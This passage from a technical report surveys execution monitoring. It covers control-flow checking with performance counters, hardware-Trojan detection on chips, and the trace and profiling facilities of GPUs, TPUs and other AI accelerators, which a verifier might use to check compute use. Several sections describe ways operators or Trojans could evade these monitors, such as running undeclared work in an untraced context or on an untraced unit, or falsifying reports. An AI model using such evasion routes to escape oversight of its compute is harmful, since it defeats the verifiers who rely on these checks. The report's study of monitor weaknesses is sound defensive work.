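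The reference model is again a control-flow graph, but each block now carries the number of events it should cause. Pott and colleagues use only events that are the same in every run of the same code, such as instructions executed, and exclude cache misses, which vary. The checker looks for a path between two recorded addresses that would produce the observed counts. If the direct path contributes the counts *p*, and one pass through each loop contributes *v₁*, *v₂* and so on, it needs whole numbers *x₁*, *x₂*, … of zero or more such that

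*m* = *p* + *x₁v₁* + *x₂v₂* + …,

where *m* is the measurement.

In an invented example, the direct path produces counts of 20 instructions, 3 branches and 4 memory loads. Each pass through one loop adds (10, 1, 2), and each pass through another adds (6, 1, 0). The checker accepts a measurement of (52, 7, 8) because it matches two passes through each loop. If an attacker inserts a block that adds (5, 1, 1), the measurement becomes (57, 8, 9). The checker rejects this run because it has five more loads than the direct path, and the loops can add only an even number of loads. If the inserted block instead adds (10, 1, 2), the counts match a third pass through the first loop, so the checker accepts the run.

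Pott and colleagues tested a program that signs a message and verifies the signature, on a RISC-V board that could record three counts at once. They recorded the program's blocks in an emulator, altered the record by adding, removing or replacing single blocks, and also changed the counts at random by up to 10 percent. The table shows how many of the altered segments (stretches of execution between two measurements) the checker rejected. The number of loops in a segment had the largest effect on the results, because more loops make more combinations of counts possible.

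| Set-up | Segments rejected | Weighted by instructions | Running time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | – | 0.81 s | – |
| 3 counters, 30 segments | 74–80% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
| 17 simulated counters, 30 segments | 89–100% | 0–13% for altered blocks, 100% for random changes | not measured | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 simulated counters, 102,619 segments | 100% | 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

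With the counters the board actually has, the checker rejected about three quarters of the altered segments, but these were short. It accepted alterations to the few long, loop-heavy segments where nearly all the computation took place, so it gave the program almost no protection. In the same set-up, it rejected at least 92 percent of the altered segments of a simpler program that only printed a greeting.

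Extra measurement points solved this problem but made the program take more than 14 times as long to run. The perfect score also depends on 17 simultaneous counters, more than the board has. Some of the delay comes from the unoptimised prototype, and Pott and colleagues think they could halve the measurement overhead. Only 788 of the 102,619 segments were distinct, so storing earlier results would cut the checking time to 1 minute 9 seconds. But the prototype did its checking on a separate server processor rather than inside an enclave, so nobody has yet measured the complete system with live checks.

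The method is designed never to reject a legal run, which matters to an operator whose work would stop at every false alarm. This guarantee requires a complete graph. Pott and colleagues analysed the binary with Ghidra, which did not find all the targets of indirect jumps, so they needed a modified compiler to supply the missing ones.

### Combining software and hardware monitoring

Software monitors use fewer resources than a continuous trace and can observe events such as logins directly, but an attacker who takes over the system can falsify their records. In *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026) propose checking these records against a hardware trace. The analysis would run on a separate subsystem that the monitored processor can neither read nor change.

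The paper's example is a login service that checks a password and then a second factor before it opens a session. It also has a maintenance path that writes a diagnostic log and then verifies a signed token. An attacker sends a request that looks like a maintenance request and exploits a fault to jump from the logging block to their own code. That code marks the second factor as verified, alters the software monitor's records, and opens a session.

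The software record now shows an ordinary maintenance request that ended in a refusal, followed by a session that does not quite fit. A reader would probably suspect a configuration error. The hardware trace shows a jump from the logging block to an address outside the model, and a session without a second-factor check. The disagreement between the two records is further evidence of tampering. When Sachenbacher and colleagues feed both records into an attack tree, a diagram that links an observed anomaly to its possible causes, the diagnosis changes from a maintenance problem to a serious intrusion.

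This is a worked scenario. The group has implemented parts of the system but has not connected them, and the paper contains no measurements of cost or detection. The likely sources of error it lists are lost trace data, a wrongly configured trace unit, code that the program loads or generates while running, and attacks on the monitor.

Because hardware monitoring takes a lot of computation and bandwidth, Sachenbacher and colleagues want to switch it on only when the software monitor finds something suspicious. This would save money, but it would weaken the argument that the hardware monitor is independent of the software, because an attacker who falsified the software record without leaving an anomaly would never trigger the hardware monitor. A verifier could reduce this risk by also switching the hardware monitor on at random times, although the paper does not discuss this.

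### Who makes the model and keeps it current

Each of these methods requires someone to produce a model of the particular program. In Geden and Rasmussen's method, the verifier builds the model from the source code and loads it into the security module at deployment. In *TRACES*, the verifier keeps a copy of the modified binary, or its hash, and derives the legal paths from the binary. Backer and colleagues' table comes with the software, so the software's supplier would probably make it. Someone would also have to give the chip the decryption key and stop attackers from substituting their own table, since encryption alone does not prevent this.

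A reference model can also be built from recorded runs, without analyzing the binary. Pott and colleagues mention an earlier system whose designers recorded harmless runs and treated the paths in them as the legal ones. However, a rare legal path, such as the handling of an unusual error, may never occur during the recording, and the monitor would then reject it when it occurs later. Binary analysis tends to accept illegal paths instead, because it has to allow for every target that an indirect jump might have.

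Even a tiny software update makes most of a model obsolete. If a programmer adds one four-byte instruction to block A of the login routine, blocks B, C and D all move up by four bytes. Every legal jump involves at least one of these blocks, so all four signatures change. A monitor with the old table would raise an alarm at the first jump, even though the program is correct. The supplier therefore has to generate a new table for each release and install it with the program.

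In *HPCCFA*, the program's enclave contains the hash of the one checker it trusts, and the checker contains the model of the program. So updating the program requires a new checker, whose hash must go into the program's enclave. Pott and colleagues decided against sharing one checker among several programs because updating any of them would force changes to all the others. They also had to measure how each type of instruction affects the counters on their board, and would have to repeat this for another processor architecture.

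*TRACES* locks program memory only during a checked run, so programs can be updated between runs. But the hash covers all ordinary program memory, so updating one program also changes the expected hash for the others. The verifier must know about every legitimate change in advance to distinguish an update from an attack.

A program patched after an attack is a new binary and needs a new reference model. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a tool called SABRE that uses a full log to locate the instruction that corrupted a jump, then patches the binary without needing the source code. Once the patched program has its own model, the verifier must withdraw the old one. Otherwise an operator could reinstall the vulnerable version with its matching model and pass every check. This risk is an inference, but it applies to any scheme in which an old program and its model remain valid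 as a pair.

Programs that create or load code while running are harder still, because part of the binary does not exist when the supplier makes the model. Sachenbacher and colleagues list this among the cases where it is difficult to map a trace back to blocks. A verifier could forbid such programs. It could instead require the software that generates the code to report each new piece, but it would then have to trust that software as well.

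### What a match proves

A match means that the model allows the observed run, but the model usually allows far more than the programmer intended. Sachenbacher and colleagues cite work on control-flow bending, in which attackers gain extensive control over a program while following only paths in its static graph. The replaced password in the four-block example is a simple case of this kind. A more detailed model excludes some of these attacks, as Geden and Rasmussen show with their copies of variables, but it takes more work to make and check.

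A model made from a binary includes any flaws in the binary. If a supplier hides a back door that accepts a secret password in the login routine, the jumps through it are part of the control-flow graph, so the monitor treats them as legal. This is a serious defect when an operator the verifier distrusts wrote both the program and its model, because a match then shows only that the operator ran the program it declared.

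Loops make it harder to check rules about the amount of computation. A loop's control-flow graph is the same whether the program repeats it ten times or ten million times, and Pott and colleagues deliberately accept any number of passes. A training program that ran far beyond its declared limit could therefore still match the reference model. The logs in *TRACES* include loop counts, which a verifier could compare with a declared figure. But someone would have to include the limit in the reference model and justify it from the rule, since it does not follow from the program.

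All these comparisons also rely on the hardware that produces the evidence. Pott and colleagues assume that the processor and its counters have no faults, and Caulfield and colleagues exclude attacks that modify the hardware of the *TRACES* device. If a core departs from the expected execution but outputs signals that match it, the run will pass the comparison even if the reference model is perfect.

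## When the core itself may be malicious

Software monitors rely on a trustworthy processor, but a hardware Trojan can copy data to the wrong place while every jump in the program follows the control-flow graph. A verifier would need a reference model of the hardware to detect the Trojan, but a third-party core usually comes without a trusted design from which to build one.

### Why the supplier's design is not a reference

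An integrator that buys a memory controller as source code could compare the finished chip with that code and might discover changes the foundry made. But if the supplier hid a Trojan in the source code, the chip would still match the code, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the Trojan.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals such a Trojan, because its designer adds a trigger that keeps it inactive until a chosen moment. *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2010) describes two kinds of trigger. A time trigger can be a 40-bit counter, which takes about 18 minutes to run out at 1 GHz. Random tests typically last no more than millions of cycles, or a few milliseconds. A data trigger can activate the Trojan when one particular value arrives at one particular address. A 64-bit processor has 2¹²⁸ combinations of value and address, so a random test has practically no chance of finding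 the right one.

A buyer could run the same program on several processors from different designers and accept the majority result, but Waksman and Sethumadhavan thought this would take too much design effort and power and slow the system too much. They looked instead for relationships that must hold between the parts of a single processor. For example, if the decoder has decoded only one memory-write instruction, the cache should not send out two writes. They estimated that their detectors would need less than 2 KB of storage per core and would not slow the processor.

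### A policy controller with two sources of information

In *Security Assurance for System-on-Chip Designs With Untrusted IPs* (2017), Basak, Bhunia and colleagues apply a similar idea to a whole SoC. They want the chip to work safely even if some of its bought blocks contain Trojans that interfere with other blocks. Such a block might read, alter or divert messages meant for another block, or pose as a different block.

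The design builds on the group's earlier architecture, in which a programmable policy controller stores the chip's security rules. A wrapper around each block reports important events to the controller and can deny that block access to other blocks. For example, a rule might forbid block B from reading the first 16 registers of block A during a secret computation. A's wrapper reports when the computation starts. If B's wrapper then reports a request for register 7, the controller refuses it.

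A Trojan in B can defeat this rule by sending the wrapper a request for register 28 while sending A a request for register 7. This takes very little circuitry, because shifting binary 7 two places to the left gives 28. The policy controller receives a request outside the protected range and allows it.

The wrapper may also contain a Trojan, since the block's supplier usually provides it. Basak and colleagues use the trace unit beside the block as a second source. When the chip starts, the policy controller sets the trace unit to detect the same events as the wrapper. During operation, it compares their reports. If the wrapper fails to report an event or reports a different one, the policy controller can switch to relying on the trace unit alone. The trace unit sends these reports through a separate port, so they do not take up the trace output that engineers use.

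In their 2016 proposal, Basak and colleagues wanted to use debug hardware to reduce the need for custom wrappers. The later design keeps the wrappers and uses the debug hardware to check them.

### Correlated events

Comparing the wrapper with the trace unit can reveal a false report, but it does not show whether the block's behaviour was legitimate. Basak and colleagues point out that an integrator without a trusted design still knows the main features of a block, such as the number of stages in a processor's pipeline. From these it can derive rules that any honest design of that kind should obey. The rules concern "micro-architecturally correlated events", which are events in different parts of a block that have to occur together or in a certain order:

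- In a simple processor, one load or store instruction produces one request to memory.
- A processor jumps to a new address only after a branch instruction or an interrupt.
- A memory controller that serves requests in order of arrival always serves the oldest one first.
- A router sends a packet only to the address stored with it.

The designers add security monitors to each wrapper to check these rules. These circuits record recent events at chosen points inside the block. They send their records to the policy controller only when the block tries to communicate with the rest of the chip in a way that the integrator considers critical. The policy controller can hold the communication until the check is complete, which delays the communication. It can also let the communication through and halt the system if the check fails, which adds almost no delay but may allow some harm before the halt.

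The paper's main example is a malicious memory controller. A program is working with secret data when the processor has to make room in its cache, so it writes some of the data back to a protected part of memory. This write, to address X, triggers the Trojan. The memory controller adds a second write to address Y, which belongs to an external device. The attacker could then run a program that asks for output from the device. A second Trojan in the wrapper has the same trigger and suppresses the record of events. Inside the memory controller, the events are as follows:

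| Point in the memory controller | Without the Trojan | With the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Request buffer | Write to X | Write to X |
| Scheduler | Write to X | Write to X |
| Interface to memory | Write to X | Write to X, write to Y |

The defence has four steps:

1. The policy controller has ordered the wrapper to hold every access to protected memory until a check is complete, so neither write goes through yet.
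2. The trace unit reports two writes, while the security monitors report nothing. The policy controller concludes that the wrapper is malicious.
3. The policy controller orders the monitors to send their records.
4. The records show that the write to Y appeared at the interface without passing through the request buffer and the scheduler. This breaks a rule, so the policy controller drops the write.

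The last step relies on records from a wrapper that the policy controller has just found to be malicious. Basak and colleagues say the trace unit could also verify these records, but do not show how.

Correlated events are also much less complete than a full reference model. If the Trojan changed the data in the write to X instead of adding another write, the sequence of events would stay the same. Integrators can also monitor the data paths, but according to the paper, some will probably leave these monitors out to save area and power. An AI accelerator whose multiplication unit occasionally returned a wrong product could likewise read and write memory exactly as expected. This is an inference, since the paper does not cover accelerators.

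### The test chip

Basak and colleagues tried the design on their own model of an SoC, written in a hardware description language. The model contains a simple processor, a memory controller, an encryption unit, a Fourier transform unit, a serial peripheral controller, and debug hardware based on a simplified version of Arm's CoreSight. They tested the model's functions in simulation and estimated its area and power for a 32-nanometre manufacturing process, but did not make a physical chip.

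For the processor, the security monitors added between 6 and 11 percent to the area and power of a core that already had an ordinary security wrapper. The increase depended on how many kinds of Trojan the monitors were meant to catch. The smallest version observed the processor at three points. A larger version also observed the results of the arithmetic unit, so it could detect a jump taken when its condition had not been met.

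Monitors can increase the area of a small block by a much larger percentage. The serial controller occupied only about 0.005 square millimetres, and Basak and colleagues note that monitors could add significantly to a block of this size. But even doubling its area would add only 0.04 percent to the model chip's 13.1 square millimetres. An 11 percent increase in the processor's 0.35 square millimetres would add 0.3 percent. The memory controller was larger than the processor, at 0.63 square millimetres, and Basak and colleagues consider the monitors' share of the whole chip insignificant for all three blocks.

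These estimates leave out the extra circuitry and rules that the policy controller would need. The paper also does not measure the delay caused by holding communications. It discusses attacks as worked scenarios and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

The design reuses debug circuits but also adds security monitors, which are new hardware. The trace unit is used to check the wrapper, while evidence of a Trojan inside the block comes mainly from the monitors. The monitors need connections to points inside the block, which the supplier would normally have to provide. An integrator would therefore depend on the supplier it distrusts for access to the signals it wants to check.

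### Whether the suppliers are independent

In the memory controller example, one supplier makes both the block and its wrapper, so it can give the Trojans in them the same trigger. The policy controller detects the attack only because the trace unit still reports correctly. Basak and colleagues assume that malicious components do not collude. The trace unit comes from the firm that supplies the debug hardware, and Basak and colleagues expect independent firms to choose different triggers. Detection can therefore still work if the trace unit contains a Trojan, as long as that Trojan does not become active at the same time.

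This assumption is reasonable for a rogue employee or a single dishonest supplier, but much weaker for an attacker who can influence two suppliers. The two Trojans could coordinate without exchanging messages on the chip, by waiting for the same address or counting the same number of clock cycles after the chip starts. Waksman and Sethumadhavan also assume that only one part of a processor is compromised, and they concede that a hostile state might buy out entire teams and produce an undetectable design. That possibility is hard to dismiss if the chip is meant to provide evidence between rival states.

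Basak and colleagues go further and assume that Trojans in different parts of the same block do not collude, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will change as little as possible. But one supplier designs all these parts and could also insert the write to Y into the request buffer and the scheduler. The write would then have the expected history, and the rule in the example would no longer catch it.

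The comparison between wrapper and trace unit also loses most of its value when one firm designs both the core and its trace unit, which is common (Arm, for example, supplies both). A dishonest firm could make the trace unit omit the extra write whenever the Trojan was active, and the policy controller would then receive two matching false reports. A trace unit from a different firm would help, but it would still rely on signals from the core, which a malicious core could falsify.

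The same problem probably affects AI accelerators, because a vendor that designs its own cores is also likely to design or choose the trace units and performance counters. Agreement between them would be evidence against accidental faults, but only weak evidence that the vendor is honest. A verifier would need evidence from a component that the vendor did not make or control. For example, if another firm made the memory chips, a record of the writes they received could reveal an extra write.

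Basak and colleagues also trust the integrator, which writes the policy controller's rules and connects the monitors. A dishonest integrator could leave out a rule. Having independent suppliers does not protect against the foundry either, since it makes the block, the wrapper and the trace unit together and could alter all three.

The reports also have to reach the policy controller intact. *Resilient System-on-Chip Designs With NoC Fabrics* (Deb Nath, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with two of the same authors, identifies this requirement as a major limitation of the earlier architecture. Many large chips connect their blocks through a network of routers, which a malicious block might reconfigure to send secret data to an accomplice. Checking every message at one policy controller would also congest the network. The follow-up design therefore puts small policy units beside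 the blocks for local decisions and keeps a central unit for decisions that affect the whole chip.

### A trusted checker outside the processor

Another approach is to distrust the whole processor and place one trusted component outside it. *TrustGuard* (Ghosh, 2017), a Princeton doctoral dissertation, calls this the Containment Architecture with Verified Output (CAVO). A separate chip, the Sentry, sits on the only connection between the computer and the outside world. It releases data only if they result from the correct execution of an approved program. The processor may still calculate wrongly or read secrets, but the Sentry is meant to stop the results from leaving.

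The Sentry can be much simpler than the processor, so its makers could verify its design mathematically and manufacture it in a trusted factory with older technology. Its reference model is the instruction set, which defines the correct result of every instruction. The Sentry therefore does not need the processor's design to check the results:

1. The processor sends the Sentry the results of the instructions it completes and the data it loads from memory.
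2. The Sentry repeats each calculation using its own copy of the registers and compares the results.
3. To detect changes to data in memory, the Sentry computes an authentication code for each small block of data and checks the code when the data return. A tree of hashes prevents the processor from substituting an old block with its old code.
4. Output waits in a buffer until the Sentry has checked everything on which it depends.

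If the processor multiplies 1,000 by 3 and reports 4,000, the Sentry calculates 3,000 and blocks any output that depends on the error. Ghosh cites research showing that a multiplier that gets the product of even one pair of 64-bit numbers wrong can reveal a private key of RSA, a widely used encryption method.

The Sentry can keep up with a faster processor because it already has the reported results. When each instruction needs the result of the one before, the processor must execute them in sequence, but the Sentry can check four at once by provisionally accepting the reported inputs. If an input is false, the check on the instruction that produced it will fail. Some operations are also easier to check than to perform. If the processor divides *A* by *B* and reports a quotient *Q* and a remainder *R*, the Sentry can test whether *A* = *QB* + *R* with one multiplication and one addition.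 It would also have to check that *R* is smaller than *B*, because otherwise a quotient of zero and a remainder of *A* would pass.

Ghosh simulated twelve kinds of malicious behaviour, including wrong arithmetic, inserted instructions, altered memory and unapproved programs. The design detected or contained all of them. He also measured the slowdown on eleven benchmark programs, using a simulated 2 GHz Arm processor with one core and a link to the Sentry of 10 GB per second:

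| Sentry's clock speed | Instructions checked at once | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MHz | 4 | 37.2% |
| 750 MHz | 4 | 15.3% |
| 1 GHz | 2 | 35.9% |
| 1 GHz | 4 | 8.5% |
| 1 GHz | 8 | 6.1% |
| 1.5 GHz | 4 | 6.5% |

At 1 GHz with four instructions at once, the system used 28.7 percent more energy than the unprotected processor. The authentication codes and hashes caused much of the remaining slowdown and alone slowed the processor by 5.8 percent.

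CAVO does not assume that suppliers on the same chip act independently, but it has other demanding requirements. The processor needs new circuits to send its results, handle the authentication codes and wait when the Sentry falls behind, so the method does not work with existing chips. A trusted party must also assemble the circuit board so that no hidden connection bypasses the Sentry. A malicious processor can still leak information through timing or power use, or disable the computer by calculating wrongly. The Sentry controls only what leaves the system, so an operator could run an undeclared program if its results stayed inside.

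The design would be hard to transfer directly to an AI accelerator. The simulated processor executed about two billion instructions per second, so the link could carry roughly five bytes per instruction. At five bytes per operation, an accelerator performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need a link of five million GB per second. A practical checker would have to verify larger units of work, such as whole matrix products, and Ghosh did not design or test one.

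### Testing a finished chip without its design

The designs by Basak and colleagues and by Ghosh both require changes before manufacture, but a buyer of a finished processor can do little more than run programs and observe the results. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to make such tests more likely to activate a Trojan. They reason that attackers prefer rare events as triggers, and that processors with the same instruction set have many rare events in common. An open processor design can therefore help a tester prepare programs for a closed one.

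The group first ran benchmark programs on a simulated open processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and looked for signals that were rarely active. They measured rarity by the share of time a two-state signal spent in its less common state, or by how often a wider signal changed value. Software then traced each rare signal back to the instructions that could affect it, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a short program to trigger the rare activity. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again.

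Hasan and colleagues ran the resulting programs on two other processors, which they treated as closed. Marocchino has the same instruction set as the original but a different internal structure, while PicoRV32 has a similar but not identical instruction set. With a rarity threshold of 5 percent, the programs activated 253 of 304 rare events on Marocchino (83 percent) and 86 of 101 on PicoRV32 (85 percent). Coverage on Marocchino ranged from 79 percent in the units that fetch instructions and access memory to 100 percent in the decoder. For triggers that require a combination of events, coverage ranged from about 60 to nearly 100 percent.

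The threshold is less demanding than the paper's abstract suggests when it refers to "the rarest 5% of events". It covers every signal with a rarity value of up to 5 percent, which on PicoRV32 was 101 of the 182 events. An attacker could choose a much rarer trigger, such as the combination of one value and one address that Waksman and Sethumadhavan describe. The open design would not help a tester work out which combination the attacker had chosen.

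Activating a trigger also does not guarantee that a tester will detect the Trojan, because its effects may not show in the program's output. The experiments counted possible triggers and did not test whether anyone would notice the effects. Hasan and colleagues could measure coverage because they simulated open designs with visible internal signals. The buyer of a finished chip would not see these signals and could not tell how many rare events the tests had activated. Performance counters or trace might show some of these events, but the buyer would then have to trust the vendor's debug hardware.

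The method also needs an open design with the same or a similar instruction set, which a tester may not find for a proprietary AI accelerator.

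## Debug and trace facilities in AI accelerators

A verifier who cannot change an accelerator's design has to use whatever debug and trace facilities the vendor built in. An instruction trace covers most of what a processor core does. But an AI accelerator divides its work among several kinds of circuit, some of which have no program of their own, so the verifier has to find out which circuits each facility covers and how much detail it records.

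### The parts of an accelerator

Suppose a program multiplies two large matrices on a GPU. The server's CPU, called the host, puts a launch command in a queue. Control processors on the GPU read the command and divide the work among the compute units. Each unit is a small processor, and a large GPU has more than a hundred of them. A unit holds many groups of threads and switches to another group when one has to wait. The threads in a group execute the same instruction on different data. Nvidia calls such a group a warp, and AMD calls it a wave.

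A matrix engine inside each unit does most of the arithmetic. In a GPU, this engine has no program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. It starts work when a warp sends it an instruction. An instruction to multiply two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications, but an instruction trace contains one entry for all of them.

Data-movement engines copy blocks of numbers between memory and the compute units, and chip-to-chip links exchange results with other accelerators. These circuits mostly follow lists of transfers, so a control-flow graph captures little of their behavior. Counters can measure how much data these circuits move.

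The control processors are the hardest part to observe. The profilers that Nvidia, AMD and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer customers mainly cover the work these processors hand out, not the firmware they run. A verifier could therefore know every kernel that ran without knowing whether someone had altered the firmware.

### Counters and kernel logs

Nvidia's monitoring software, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), covers most of the other parts. It reports how busy the compute units, matrix engines and memory are, and how much traffic crosses PCIe, the connection to the host, and NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs. Nvidia recommends these measurements for continuous, low-overhead monitoring of a cluster. But they are averages over an interval and don't identify which kernels were responsible. If the matrix engines were active for 60 percent of the last second, one kernel may have kept them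 busy for 0.6 seconds, or hundreds of kernels may have used them on and off.

Developers who need more detail use CUPTI, a library for building profilers. According to Nvidia, it can count instructions, memory accesses, cache hits and branches on GPUs including the Hopper and Blackwell generations. When a metric needs more raw counters than the hardware can record at once, CUPTI runs the kernel several times, restores its data between runs, and combines the results. Nvidia warns that the results will be wrong unless the workload behaves the same way each time. An operator is unlikely to accept repeated kernels in production training, so a verifier would probably have to choose metrics that need only one run of the kernel. Nvidia also notes that on Ampere and older chips, some groups of DCGM metrics cannot be collected together because they use the same hardware.

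CUPTI can also read counters at fixed intervals and timestamp each reading in nanoseconds. Larger chips and heavier loads lower the maximum sampling rate that avoids overflowing the buffer. This is inconvenient for a verifier, who would probably be most interested in large accelerators under heavy load.

A different CUPTI function logs each kernel and memory copy. Programs often launch many kernels together as a "CUDA graph", and logging them individually used to require software changes that slowed the program. According to a reply in *Cuda graph profiling questions*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a hardware event system can greatly reduce this slowdown, but only on Blackwell GPUs and certain platforms.

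Google's profiler for TPUs, XProf, has similar layers. Slides from Google Cloud list performance counters and hardware utilisation at the lowest level, and the compiled model's operations above them. They also describe a global timestamp counter that synchronises thousands of accelerators. Google built the counter for performance analysis, but it would also help a verifier work out which chips were working on the same computation. Google reports that XProf's CPU overhead during intensive language-model work is under 0.28 percent on TPUs and about 2.3 percent on GPUs.

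Vendors have also begun to collect such measurements centrally. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a software agent that runs on each enrolled machine and gathers a description of the machine and recurring DCGM measurements. The agent runs on the operator's system, so the operator could alter its reports.

### Sampled instruction addresses

Developers can use CUPTI's program-counter sampling to find out which code did the work. At a fixed interval, a sampler in each compute unit picks a random active warp and records the address of its current instruction and what the warp is waiting for, if anything. Users can set the interval to any power of two from 2⁵ to 2³¹ clock cycles, or 16 nanoseconds to about one second at 2 GHz. Nvidia describes the overhead of continuous sampling as minimal but gives no figure. Short intervals can cause the hardware to drop samples, and the library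 counts the dropped samples.

The samples show how often each instruction appeared, but not in what order. CUPTI also provides the function name and a checksum of the compiled kernel. These would help a verifier match the samples to a declared program, but host software supplies them, and a simple checksum offers little protection against deliberate forgery. For kernels compiled at runtime, CUPTI can provide the binary when it is loaded, so a verifier could at least obtain a copy.

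The library can sample only one CUDA context, roughly one program's session, on a GPU at a time. This is a bigger gap for a verifier, because an operator could declare one program and run another in a second context, and the samples would cover only the declared program. Comparing the samples with counters for the whole device might reveal the undeclared one. This is an inference, since Nvidia designed the sampling for programmers studying their own code.

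*Xtrace* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Nvidia's sampling tool to study how much FlashAttention-3 changes when profilers insert probes, short pieces of code that write timestamps to memory. FlashAttention-3 is a kernel for the attention step in language models, with a producer warp that loads data and consumer warps that do the calculations. The samples showed that one inserted instruction spent 77 percent of its time waiting for an earlier write. Sampling can therefore trace a delay to a single instruction, even in a complicated kernel on a modern GPU.

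Probes provide the order and timing that samples lack, but they change the program. In tests on three kernels, two existing tools slowed the kernels by 3.8 to 75.6 percent and preserved only 8 to 48 percent of the original instructions, because the compiler arranged the code differently once it contained probes. Xtrace inserts its probes after compilation and stores their data in registers the kernel is not using at that point. On Nvidia and AMD chips, it preserved 94 to 98 percent of the instructions and added 0.9 to 2.8 percent to the running time.

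Overhead this low might be acceptable in production. Xtrace also works on kernels whose source code is secret. But a kernel with probes has a different hash from the declared one, so the verifier would have to approve the modified version too.

### Instruction trace on AMD and AWS chips

AMD's thread trace is the closest equivalent to a processor's trace unit. Circuits in the GPU record each wave's path through a kernel, how long each instruction took and where the wave stalled. AMD's *Using thread trace* lists full support for the Instinct MI200, MI300 and MI350 series and describes the method as suitable for one or a few kernel runs. The user does not have to change the kernel, but the decoder needs the compiled code, as it does for a processor trace.

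The hardware can trace only one compute unit in each shader engine, which is a group of compute units. Users select the shader engines with a 32-bit mask, so they can trace at most 32 units at once. AMD's *ROCprof Trace Decoder and thread trace APIs* strongly recommends tracing one shader engine at a time to avoid losing data. The decoder reports when data is missing.

A small kernel may not send any work to the unit being traced, which leaves the trace empty. AMD also lets users stop a program from using particular units. An operator who knew which unit the verifier was tracing could therefore keep undeclared work off it. The verifier would need to choose the unit unpredictably and check that the declared program used every unit.

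Thread trace can also disturb the workload. When a user selects individual kernels for tracing, AMD's software runs those kernels one at a time by default, which could slow a program that normally runs several together. AMD gives no figure for the slowdown. If a user instead starts tracing in the middle of a kernel, the decoder may not be able to find the addresses of some instructions.

AWS's AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, have separate engines for matrix and vector operations. The AWS profiler records data movements and the instructions executed on each engine, so it covers parts that a GPU's instruction trace shows only indirectly. AWS attributes the profiler's "near zero overhead" to dedicated profiling hardware on the chip, but gives no measurement. According to AWS, the newer Neuron Explorer supports all three generations of Trainium and the second generation of Inferentia. The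 detailed hardware profile is off by default, but users can switch it on.

### CoreSight in accelerators

Some accelerators contain Arm's CoreSight debug circuits, as does the Zynq chip that Wahab and colleagues used. Habana Labs, which Intel later bought, added an interface for these circuits to its open-source Linux driver in 2019. *habanalabs* (Shpigelman, 2019) lists seven CoreSight components that users can configure. They include a bus monitor that filters transfers by address, a set of performance counters for up to ten types of event, and a unit that records selected hardware events. The others combine, timestamp and store the data. None of the seven traces a processor's instructions, so the interface is better suited to checking memory traffic than control flow.

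The trace goes to the accelerator's own memory. Users have to configure the components through the kernel driver because some registers contain sensitive information. This first patch contained the common code and only a placeholder for Goya, Habana's inference chip. The Linux kernel also has a CoreSight file for Gaudi, Habana's training accelerator (history log of *gaudi_coresight.c*).

Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 uses Hexagon cores. Lauterbach, which makes debugging tools, says on its product page *Hexagon Debugger & Trace* that engineers can halt these cores through JTAG and record their execution with CoreSight. The trace can go to an on-chip buffer, to memory or to an external port, depending on what the chip and device provide. This shows that the cores support tracing, but not that Qualcomm leaves it available on the cards it sells. Siemens's *Meta: Debug framework for RISC-V AI chips*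 advertises a video on debugging complex accelerators, but the comparison below omits Meta's framework because Siemens doesn't name a chip or the events that engineers can observe.

| Chip and facility | Events visible | Level of detail | Continuous or sampled | Slowdown | Customer use in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs, DCGM | Compute, matrix, memory and link activity | Averages over an interval | Continuous | "Low", no figure | Yes |
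| Nvidia GPUs, CUPTI counters at intervals | Instructions, memory accesses, cache hits | Counts with timestamps | Sampled | No figure | Yes, subject to permissions |
| Nvidia GPUs, CUPTI address sampling | Instruction addresses, reasons for waiting | Single instructions, without order | Sampled | "Minimal", no figure | Yes, one context at a time |
| AMD Instinct, thread trace | Instructions, timing, stalls, some counters | Each instruction on selected units | Continuous during a short recording | No figure | Yes, but intended for a few kernels |
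| Intel Gaudi, CoreSight | Bus transfers, hardware events, counters (from Habana's common driver code) | Transfers and counts | Continuous during a recording | No figure | Through the kernel driver |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia2 | Instructions on each engine, data movements | Single instructions and transfers | Continuous during a recording | "Near zero", no figure | Yes, off by default |
| Google TPUs, XProf | Model operations, counters, utilisation | Operations and counts | During a profiling session | Under 0.28% CPU overhead (Google's figure) | Yes, for profiling |
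| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100, CoreSight | Execution of Hexagon cores | Core trace | Continuous during a recording | No figure | Unclear |

"Customer use" in the table assumes that the customer has the necessary permissions. For example, Nvidia restricted counter profiling to administrators in version 10.2 of its CUDA software.

### The data rate of a whole accelerator

These facilities cannot provide a complete instruction trace of a large GPU, and the amount of data makes one impractical anyway. The data rate of such a trace is

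compute units × instructions per second in each unit × bytes per instruction.

Suppose an accelerator has 300 compute units, each unit executes two billion instructions per second, and each instruction needs one byte of trace, including its timing. These are illustrative round numbers, not a particular chip's specifications. The accelerator would produce 600 GB of trace per second, or about 52 petabytes per day.

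Writing this trace to memory would use 12 percent of an assumed memory bandwidth of 5 TB per second. Sending it to the host would require more than nine times the capacity of a 64 GB per second connection. Decoding it would be even harder, because AMD notes that thread trace tends to generate gigabytes per second, while software processes only megabytes per second. A decoder that handled 500 MB per second would need 20 minutes to process the trace from one second of the accelerator's work.

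A verifier could reduce the data by recording only control flow. The simplest loop that Weiss and Schulz measured needed 0.206 bits per instruction. At that rate, the accelerator would produce about 15 GB per second, which could pass through the host connection but would add up to 1.3 petabytes per day. The real rate would probably be higher, because a compute unit switches between many warps and the trace would have to identify the warp for each packet.

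The table compares complete traces with smaller records. The numbers of kernels and counters and the size of each entry are also assumptions. The 1 MB summary of sampled addresses matches the default size of a CUPTI buffer, which holds about 5,500 addresses with all their stall reasons.

| Record from one accelerator | Average data rate | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every instruction on all units, with timing | 600 GB/s | 52 PB |
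| Control flow on all units, at the simple loop's rate | 15 GB/s | 1.3 PB |
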